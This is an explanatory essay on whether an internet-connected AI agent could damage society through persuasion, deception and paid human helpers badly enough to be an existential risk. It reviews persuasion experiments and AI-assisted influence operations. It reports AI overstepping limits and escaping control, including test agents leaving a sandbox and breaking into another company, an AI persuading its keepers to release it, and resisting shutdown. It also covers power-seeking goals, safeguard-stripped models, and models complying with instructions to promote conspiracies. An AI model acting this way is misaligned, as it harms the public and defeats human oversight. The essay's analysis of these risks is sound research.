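# Could an AI with internet access damage society badly enough to threaten humanity's future?

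## The claim and its five premises

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The best-known accounts involve physical means, such as engineered viruses, hijacked weapons or machines that build other machines. In another version, a capable AI with an internet connection would need no body or weapon of its own because it could act through people. It could persuade, deceive, pay or divide them, or make them depend on it, until a society could no longer govern or protect itself. An AI that damaged a society this way, by changing what people believe, whom they trust and how they act together, would be a destructive social force. That phrase is a description with no settled meaning in the field, but the worry goes back at least to 2014.

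### From text to action

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it further to give useful answers. On its own, it only produces text, and any further effects depend on what the person reading it does.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code environment or an email account. A developer writes software that looks for commands in the AI model's output. When the model produces a command to open a page or send an email, the software executes it and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the task ends. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say the leading companies are working towards general agents, which would plan, act and pursue goals across almost everything a person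 can do.

Internet access covers both reading and acting. An agent that can only read the web affects the world mainly through its answers to users, though the distinction is not absolute, since requesting a web page sends a message to a server. An agent that can also act reaches people who never opened a chat window and who may not know that software is writing to them. Its channels to them include the following.

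| Channel | What an agent can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Public posts | Address strangers in large numbers and answer their replies |
| Private messages | Hold a long conversation with one person and adjust to what that person writes |
| Accounts | Appear as a person or an organisation with a name and a history |
| Payments | Buy advertising, services and cooperation |
| Hired workers | Have people run errands, make deliveries or operate equipment |
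| Code | Automate the other channels, or break into computers |
| Other AI systems | Divide work among many agents, or supply text to assistants that people already trust |

Many agents that work together, for instance by running a network of fake personas, form an AI swarm.

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to get an old piano out of a third-floor flat by Friday. The agent emails two removal firms for a price, picks the cheaper one and pays the deposit with a card its user supplied. It then writes to the building manager to reserve the lift. The manager wants to see the movers' insurance certificate, so the agent gets it from the firm and forwards it. On Friday two men take the piano away. The agent did none of the physical work, and neither the movers nor the manager needed to know that software wrote the emails. They acted on a payment and a document, as people ordinarily do for strangers,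 and would have done the same if the piano had belonged to somebody else.

The people involved acted because they were paid and the tasks seemed routine, not because they were eloquently persuaded. This makes the claim that an AI could act through people easier to believe for small jobs than if it depended on hypnotic powers of persuasion. The method is harder to use for larger jobs because anyone involved could ask a question or refuse. If the whole job would alarm them, it has to be split into pieces small enough that nobody sees the whole.

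### Where the idea comes from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the idea an influential form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human beings in almost every field. Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter most if such a system were to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists them as intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom called these "superpowers", and an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization at that task. Social manipulation would let an AI recruit human supporters, persuade its keepers to release it, and push states and organisations towards a course of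 action.

People play only a modest part in Bostrom's takeover scenario. The AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and then strikes with weapons developed through its own research. During the secret stage it uses people to do physical work for it, and Bostrom thought one compliant accomplice would probably be enough. He also considered an AI that gains power by hijacking politics or biasing the flow of information, but he suspected this would be needlessly slow for a system able to build its own machinery. The book therefore supports the idea that an AI could act through people, but gives much less support to the idea that damage to society would itself be the catastrophe.

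In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged the step from intelligence to power. He read Bostrom as claiming that a supercomputer would compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, and asked what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what the mouse does. The objection is stronger against social manipulation than against hacking, because a person can decline to act on an argument he can't answer, while a flawed computer will run whatever code exploits its flaw.

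Early discussions often assumed that the makers of a powerful AI would confine it to an isolated machine. Bostrom considered both an AI that might have to persuade people to give it internet access and one that had access from the start. Developers have since gradually connected their systems to the internet themselves. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links, and in March 2023 it began to connect ChatGPT to live web pages and outside services. By early 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had released agents that could operate a browser by clicking and typing as a user does. Developers still use sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to test or run AI systems in isolation.

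The historian Yuval Noah Harari's version of the argument does not require superintelligence. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the *New York Times* ten days after the release of the language model GPT-4, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) argued that law, money, religion and friendship all emerge from language, so a machine that has mastered language has a way to influence all of them. If any shooting were necessary, they wrote, AI "could make humans pull the trigger, just by telling us the right story". A month later, in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk to a conference on the ecological crisis, Harari (2023) argued that AI could be dangerous without becoming conscious or learning to move about the physical world, both of which science fiction had assumed were necessary.

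Harari's evidence varies in quality. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and he lost his job over it. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he found it remarkable that a chatbot could move a man to risk his career, and he asked what else it could move people to do. But this was one man, and nothing in Harari's account suggests that LaMDA was steering him toward any goal. QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, is a stronger example. Its followers, who Harari says number in the millions, gathered around anonymous online messages and treated them as scripture. As far as anyone knows, people wrote those messages, but the followers did not know who the author was, and an AI could be the unknown author of similar messages.

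Harari adds, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, that arguing politics with a disguised bot is a waste of time, because the bot has no opinions to change but can use each exchange to tailor its messages to the person. But he also expects AIs to compete for people's affections on behalf of rival politicians and products. Competing persuaders may do a lot of damage, but they also contradict each other in public, which doesn't fit well with his image of a single curtain of illusion falling over everyone.

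By 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer the neural networks behind current AI, and his colleagues had made a version of the argument about agents with superhuman abilities. In their account, an AI could learn persuasion, deception and programming by imitating people or through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for success. It could also exchange information very fast and run many copies of itself at once. They see a serious danger in an AI that combines these advantages with even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation or ordinary human moral failings.

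They do not claim to know how likely it is. They argue that people have described ways humans could irreversibly lose control of AI agents, that nobody has shown these to be impossible, and that extremely severe harm of unknown likelihood calls for precaution. This is a decent reason to build agents carefully, but it is weak evidence that the catastrophe will happen, since a great many things have not been shown to be impossible. Persuasion is also only one of the dangerous capabilities they list, so the claim that an AI would do its harm *mainly* by acting on people is narrower than theirs and needs its own support.

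### What counts as existential

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Under the second part of this definition, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived it.

A global catastrophe does grave harm across much of the world but leaves humanity able to recover. Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* lists almost 7 million deaths from COVID-19, along with a mental health crisis, broken supply chains and runaway inflation. The pandemic was a global catastrophe, but it did not come close to ending humanity's prospects. Ordinary social harm is smaller still. The essay's examples include criminals who clone voices to commit fraud and software that discriminates against some applicants for loans or jobs. These harms deserve attention whether or not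 they lead to anything worse.

A condition that is not itself a catastrophe but raises the chance of one is called an existential risk factor. For example, if a country's citizens no longer trust any public authority, the country will handle the next epidemic badly, even though the distrust kills nobody by itself. Much of the harm an AI could plausibly do to a society is of this kind. An argument that a social harm is a risk factor establishes less than an argument that it is a catastrophe.

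The essay in Scientific American, from the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, uses "existential" in yet another sense, to describe a threat to what it means to be human. According to the essay, people who hand over their judgments about whom to hire or what to watch will get worse at judging. Recommendation software leaves less room for lucky accidents, and students who no longer write essays lose a way of learning to think. The essay predicts that the species will survive all this in a poorer condition. Such a loss may be real and sad, but it is an existential catastrophe only if it is drastic and irreversible. The essay dismissed the apocalyptic sense of the word on the ground that AI applications carried out specific tasks and could not plan a chain of goals. That was a fair description of most products in 2023, but it no longer holds for agents, which are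 built to plan and carry out chains of steps.

### Who intends the harm

Suppose a speculator orders an AI to write and spread thousands of messages claiming that a sound bank is about to fail. This is misuse, which means that a person or group uses an AI to cause harm intentionally. It is also an influence operation if it is coordinated, disguised, and meant to change what the public believes or does.

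The messages could also come from an agent instructed to maximise a fund's returns, which might produce the rumour as a means to that end and keep spreading it after its operators had tried to switch it off. If they could not regain control, or could do so only with extreme difficulty, this would be loss of control. Even a serious breach can fall short of this definition. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI could still shut them down.

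Damage could also occur without anyone planning it or any system escaping. A popular chatbot might repeat a mistaken report to a million customers who had each asked in private whether their savings were safe. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar problem with election forecasts, where an AI that only predicts the result may change the vote by publishing its prediction.

The categories can overlap. Bengio and his co-authors point out that some people might deliberately release an AI that preserves and copies itself, for profit or out of malice, and this misuse would then lead to a loss of control. The differences between the categories matter most for prevention. Police can look for a speculator, and engineers can try to build an agent that accepts a shutdown, but investigators would find no culprit behind a million sincere conversations with a mistaken chatbot.

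### The argument in steps

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. They cite another scholar, Nordmann, who complained of a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which a writer first says that if one thing happened another would follow, then soon treats the first thing as if it were on its way. Their search dates from September 2024, before the spread of agents that operate a browser, and it left out books and blogs, where much of this debate takes place. The review also assesses how well people have argued for the risk, not how large the risk is. But Nordmann's complaint is fair, and the remedy is to separate the claim about AI and society into the five premises that must all be true for it to hold.

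1. Reach: a capable AI can contact and act on a great many people, or on the few who hold important positions.
2. Influence: it can change what those people believe or do by enough to matter.
3. Destructive direction: the changes damage a society's ability to govern and protect itself.
4. Not stopped in time: nobody notices and halts the process before the damage is severe.
5. Existential escalation: the damage ends in extinction or in a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

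The conclusion needs all five premises, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. If each premise has a probability of 90%, the conclusion has a probability of about 59%. If each has a probability of 50%, the result is about 3%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. They can also mislead, because the premises are not independent. An AI good enough to sway a whole population would probably also be good at persuading the people who ought to stop it not to, so anyone who accepts a strong form of influence should also raise the probability of "not stopped". If any premise is false, this argument fails, but other dangers from AI, such as help with biological weapons, are unaffected.

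The reach premise would fail if developers kept capable systems offline, or if platforms and banks became able to shut out every agent that lacked a responsible human behind it. Developers have already put capable systems online. It is still uncertain how far an agent can go before somebody objects, because opening one account is easy but keeping ten thousand active without raising suspicion is harder.

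Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Experimenters have measured AI's persuasive power directly. The premise about influence would be doubtful if they found that AI messages barely move people, that the effect fades within days, or that it changes opinions but not behavior. But a small average effect on a population would not rule out a large effect on one official or one lonely engineer. Payment can also replace persuasion, as the piano example shows.

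People disagree most sharply about the direction of the influence. Bengio and colleagues give two ways in which an AI could come to pursue something harmful without anyone intending it. Its makers may specify the goal badly, so that the system follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Or the system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in conditions that training did not cover. They argue that staying in operation and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may seek them as a means. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and the best-known sceptic in the field, replies that humans have such drives because they are built into human brains, and that nobody has a reason to build them into a machine. Even if LeCun is right, this would not refute the premise, because people can use an AI maliciously and accidents can happen without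 malice. A refutation would have to show that the combined influence from all sources is harmless or cancels out.

Evidence that defenders detect and halt such efforts early, and keep doing so as the systems improve, would refute the premise that nobody stops the process in time. People can also shut down the channel an AI is using. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined a trading AI that acquires much of the world's wealth, and another answered that the world would sooner close its stock exchanges and go back to paper contracts signed in person. Harari is pessimistic because he thinks social damage, unlike other kinds, can destroy the ability to respond. Democracies decide what to do by talking, he argued, so a society that can no longer hold a meaningful public conversation cannot regulate whatever destroyed that conversation. If he is right, waiting for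 clear proof of harm is a bad policy. But he inferred this from the importance of language in general, and it would take evidence from actual cases to show whether a society loses the ability to respond before it acts.

Of the five premises, escalation has the least support in these early statements. Harari and colleagues move from a broken public conversation to an untenable democracy, and then to a threat to the foundations of civilisation, with very little argument connecting the steps. The end of democracy in many countries would be a disaster, but people have restored democracies before. Refuting the premise would require showing that societies recover even from severe breakdowns of trust and government, and that AI does not remove whatever lets them recover. To establish it, proponents would need to explain what would make the loss permanent, whether a sudden catastrophe that a weakened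 society fails to prevent or a slow decline that eventually becomes irreversible.

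## How strongly an AI can change minds

Researchers measure persuasion much as doctors test a drug. They ask people how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and then randomly assign them either to talk to a persuader or to a control group that chats about something harmless. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Answers also drift for reasons other than persuasion, such as boredom or a second reading of the question, but this drift should be about the same in both groups. If the first group's answers moved further than the control group's, by more than luck would explain, the persuader caused the extra change.

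Suppose people who argue with an AI about rent control move from 45 to 57 on average on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, while the control group moves from 45 to 47. The effect is ten percentage points. Everybody may have shifted by ten points, or one person in ten may have gone from complete rejection to complete agreement, and the average does not show which. For actions, a ten-point effect on a petition means that ten more people in every hundred signed it, and a ten-point effect on a £1 donation means an extra ten pence per person on average. To find out how much of an effect lasts, researchers have to contact the same people weeks or months later, and some never reply.

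### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data, which left little room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

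In the first three experiments, each participant exchanged typed messages with a partner about one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The human persuaders had good reason to try, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000 and the debaters voted on which policies to argue about. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes over a career.

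| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
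| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | Six models | An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 points |

The AI beat the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Averages could hide a few gifted individuals who did better, so the researchers also estimated a score for each human persuader, the highest of which was 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

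The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them which of their earlier conversations had shifted people's views, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their score rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

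Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the gap closed and the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error under two points in either direction.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave were more generous. The format may have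 put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they presumably earn their living by talking to people and here had to type, with copying and pasting switched off.

### Why more text persuades more

A persuader who produces five times as much text can make many more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and found about 37 for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. Participants' ratings fit this pattern. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings by nearly 12 points for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned, but by only about 7 for how well they felt understood.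 Participants also found the slowed AI more human.

The researchers assigned the slowed AI at random, so we can conclude that speed and length together produced the advantage. The role of claims is less certain, because the researchers did not randomize the number of claims, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

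On this evidence, the AI argues about as well as a very good debater when both are held to the same length and speed, and it has no special insight into human weakness. In typed conversation, it can also write far more than a person. This is not very reassuring, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle, without the rest that the few world-class debaters need. The AI's advantage might be smaller in speech, since listeners can't skim, but these experiments covered only text.

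A year earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had studied the same question in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by varying the AI instead of its human rivals. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults over 707 political issues. Talking with a model shifted people's views 41 to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had trained them differently after the initial stage.

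The team also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the persuader draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one predicted to work best. This raised a small, freely downloadable model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So the safeguards that large companies put on their own products will not stop a moderately skilled group with a modest budget from getting a strongly persuasive model.

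Of eight styles of argument, supplying facts and evidence worked best. AI instructed to argue this way moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for AI given only a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's own experiences.

The models often got facts wrong. The fact-checking system rated 81% of their claims as accurate overall, but a newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by about 16 points on average and 26 among people who initially disagreed, with roughly 30% of the claims inaccurate. Yet false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the team told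 one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more convincing. A model told to supply 25 facts may run short of true ones, though nobody has shown that this explains the errors.

Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This matters for the definition of manipulation, which covers persuasion by deception. An AI can mislead people on a large scale just by arguing quickly and carelessly, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

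### Arguments fitted to the person

Harari's warning about disguised bots was based on their ability to tailor messages to each person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reported an experiment that seemed to support his warning. Its 820 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent had personal information about them. When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.7% higher than in a debate between two people. Without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

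An 81.7% increase in odds corresponds to a smaller percentage increase in probability. If the chance of moving towards a human opponent had been 50%, the odds would be one to one. Raising them by 81.7% gives odds of about 1.8 to one, or a chance of roughly 64%. The 81.7% estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%.

In far larger experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They tried three forms of personalisation, including training models on participants' age, gender, politics and stated reasons. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. When a small experiment finds a big effect and a large one finds a small effect, chance has usually inflated the small experiment's result, although these two studies also differed in models, format and topics. Neither tested personalisation based on what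 a user has confided to a chatbot over months.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that nobody had offered people who believe conspiracy theories good enough evidence against them. Psychologists had long treated these theories as a textbook case of beliefs that evidence cannot change, because they thought believers needed them for comfort or identity. The researchers asked participants to describe a theory they believed and their reasons for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about a neutral topic. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

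Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%. The drop was 16.8 points greater than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points greater in the second. More than a quarter of the believers in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they doubted the theory more than they believed it. Average belief was no different two months later. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

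The journal *Science* later attached a warning to this work. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reported that the participant screening described in the paper did not match the published analysis, and that problems with the public data made some figures hard to reproduce. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors told the journal about the mismatch themselves and said that a reanalysis upheld their findings. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and they kept the main claims of a 20% reduction that lasts two months. The more exact figures above predate the correction, so they deserve a little less confidence.

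Those conversations were mostly about old theories, for which a model's training data contains decades of rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach in the days after two shootings, when hardly anyone knew what had happened. The study recruited 472 people after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, all of whom suspected a plot. In both cases, a conversation with an AI lowered belief by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat. It also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did. In the Trump case, the AI had little evidence to offer, so it relied less on evidence and more on questions, credible sources and advice to wait until more was known, an exception to the rule that persuasion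 comes from presenting many facts.

The later effects were mixed. Two months later, after a second man was charged with trying to kill Trump, participants who had debated the AI were less inclined to think the truth would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

AI may be as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the team had stripped of its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o, with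 safeguards, had almost exactly the same effects. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it, and they came away with more trust in AI.

Some of the results favour the truth. Large changes in belief were more often away from the theory than towards it. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points away from it, and when the AI argued in favour, 7% moved that far towards it. After the experiment a second conversation corrected the false claims, and people then believed the theory less than they had at the start. Participants also wrote a social media post and said whether they would share it. Talking people out of a theory made them much less willing to post in favour of it, while talking them into one had little effect on what they would post. This matters because a false belief does less harm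 to a society when people keep it to themselves, although the posts were only mock ones.

The researchers scheduled the correction to come straight away, though. Outside an experiment, somebody has to notice the false belief first and then persuade the person to have another conversation.

Much depends on who trains and instructs the model. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the gain in false belief by about two-thirds without weakening the model's ability to debunk. A model can still mislead with true facts if it selects ones that point to a false conclusion, and even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracies. In a test of four leading models told to promote a conspiracy, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy instead and lowered belief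 by 14 points, which shows that a model can usually decline to promote falsehoods even when instructed to.

The conspiracy experiments therefore support the premise that an AI can change people's minds, but they provide little evidence about whether that influence would harm or help society. A few minutes of typed conversation can do harm or repair it. However, a believer in a conspiracy has to choose to talk to a corrective AI, and people seldom volunteer to have their minds changed, whereas a hostile operator can send messages uninvited.

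### How far this is from superhuman manipulation

Leading models can fairly be called superhuman in one narrow sense, because they persuade strangers in typed conversations better than any group of people researchers have tested against them. Social manipulation in Bostrom's sense is much harder, since the AI would have to outdo the combined efforts of the rest of civilisation. A 14-minute argument that leaves more than half of its opponents unconvinced falls far short of that.

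The experimental conditions also favored the AI, because researchers paid people about £12 an hour to read what it wrote. Outside a survey, most people would close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that how many people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so getting people's attention may be the main limit on influence. However, participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, and on average they stayed for seven. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week without being paid, sometimes about politics. This evidence doesn't establish whether AI could influence whole electorates, where rival campaigns and old loyalties are also at work.

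People had little to lose on most of the topics. British policy questions are rarely central to anyone's life, and £1 is not much money. Researchers have begun to test weightier subjects. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes an arm in which participants supply real decisions of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Until there is good evidence from such decisions, it would be rash to assume that an AI that can move people 13 points on housing policy could move them as far on whether to resign.

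The effects also fade, and faster than the early follow-ups suggested. The 2025 team found that 36 to 42% of the original effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers who ran the contest with debaters surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to distinguish from noise. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after four and a half months and chose again, and the earlier persuasion had no detectable effect. Conspiracy beliefs seem to be the exception, perhaps because people remember a specific rebuttal of a specific reason more easily than a general case for a policy.

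The fading of persuasive effects is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change a society's convictions with one conversation. It is a smaller problem for someone who only needs a person to act once, such as by making a bank transfer or handing over a password, because losing interest later doesn't undo the act. Repeated conversations might also offset the fading. Nobody yet knows whether a tenth conversation adds to the effect of the first nine, but an AI companion that someone talks to every evening would have far more than ten.

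The hardest step in persuasion is moving people from opinion to action. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that persuasion is most dangerous when it changes attitudes, because attitudes reflect what people actually do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested the link between attitudes and action with 14,779 British adults and real petitions that required a name and email address to sign. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. This answers the objection that AI only changes how people rate their opinions on a scale.

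But an approach's effect on attitudes was not significantly correlated with its effect on signing, either across the 15 combinations of model and conversation style in the first experiment or across the eight strategies in the second. Arguing with facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change minds but the worst of the eight strategies at producing signatures, although it still raised them by 16 points. A mixture of all the techniques raised them most, by nearly 24 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had been unconvinced, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had already agreed but had not yet acted.

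So a good part of what these experiments measured is mobilisation, which means getting people to act on views they already hold. Getting a supporter of nuclear disarmament to spend a minute on a petition against nuclear weapons is very different from getting someone to act against their own interests. None of these experiments asked anyone to break a rule or betray an employer, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow one that did. Mobilisation can be dangerous too, because a movement planning violence needs action from its existing sympathisers more than it needs new ones. Of these experiments, only the Kirk experiment measured support for political violence. The AI in it was trying to calm people down, and support was already low and did not change.

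Averages can also understate the danger. An AI looking for one accomplice can talk to thousands of people and continue with the few who respond, and the 7% who moved 40 points towards a conspiracy theory suggest that such people exist. But a change in someone's belief about the moon landing does not show that they would do what an AI asked. For now, the claim that an AI could recruit accomplices by argument alone is an extrapolation, and paying them or giving them a plausible pretext looks easier.

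Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make good choices, from harmful manipulation, such as frightening someone into a bad decision about their health. The company warns that behaviour in its own controlled experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The experiments with debaters mostly tested an imperfect form of rational persuasion, in which the model argued from evidence but got some of it wrong. They did not measure how well an AI can exploit fear or loneliness, which could be less effective than argument or much more effective.

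More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with Bengio as chair. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, it found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people, or that internet users were widely sharing manipulative AI content. AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists influence and manipulation as an emerging risk and AI-enabled crime and fraud as an established one. That seems a reasonable reading of what investigators had documented by February 2026, when the report came out. The later petition experiments and contest with debaters strengthen the case that the capability exists, but they don't show that anyone has used it successfully on a large scale. A lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence here than it would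 be for most crimes, because a person who has been skilfully persuaded has no particular reason to report it.

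## People who use AI to deceive or divide a society

Researchers in the persuasion experiments paid people to read, but anyone who wants to mislead a real public has to find an audience first. *Online Influence Campaigns*, a research review by Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025), distinguishes what a campaign spreads from how its operators deploy it. Those operators may be governments, political parties, hired companies, activists, or people who only want advertising revenue. Their material need not be false, because they can deceive people by hiding who is behind it.

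### Which stages AI makes cheaper

An influence operation has roughly six stages. The operators choose a target, make content, build personas to publish it, distribute it, get real people to notice it, and change what some of those people believe or do. AI has made the early stages much cheaper, but it has helped far less with the last two, which cause the harm.

Some operators now use AI to plan influence campaigns. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Senator Mark Warner says in Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) that such tools also help foreign operators work out which audiences to target. It is hard to know whether these plans are better than the ones people wrote without AI.

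The evidence is firmer for content. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had begun to use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or video. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), the site published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Publishing more articles does not necessarily mean that the site gained readers.

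Each fake persona used to require a fluent writer. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the number of fabricated stories at almost 100. About a dozen real news sites published them. This was a clever way to reach those sites' readers, but it produced only about seven articles a month over 15 months, most of them about relations between Iran and the United States. OpenAI also described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank in Latin America and hire staff who, like the movers in the piano example, did ordinary paid work without knowing whom they were working for.

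Software only partly lowers the cost of distribution, because it can post all day for almost no money but a new account has no followers. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, published after the November 2026 vote, describes a burst of activity that October by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian state-backed operation. Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to publish and boost more than 150,000 posts on X, aimed at American, Israeli and French politics at the same time. Three groups of China-linked accounts, which the research firm Graphika tracked before the midterms, got most of their attention from one another.

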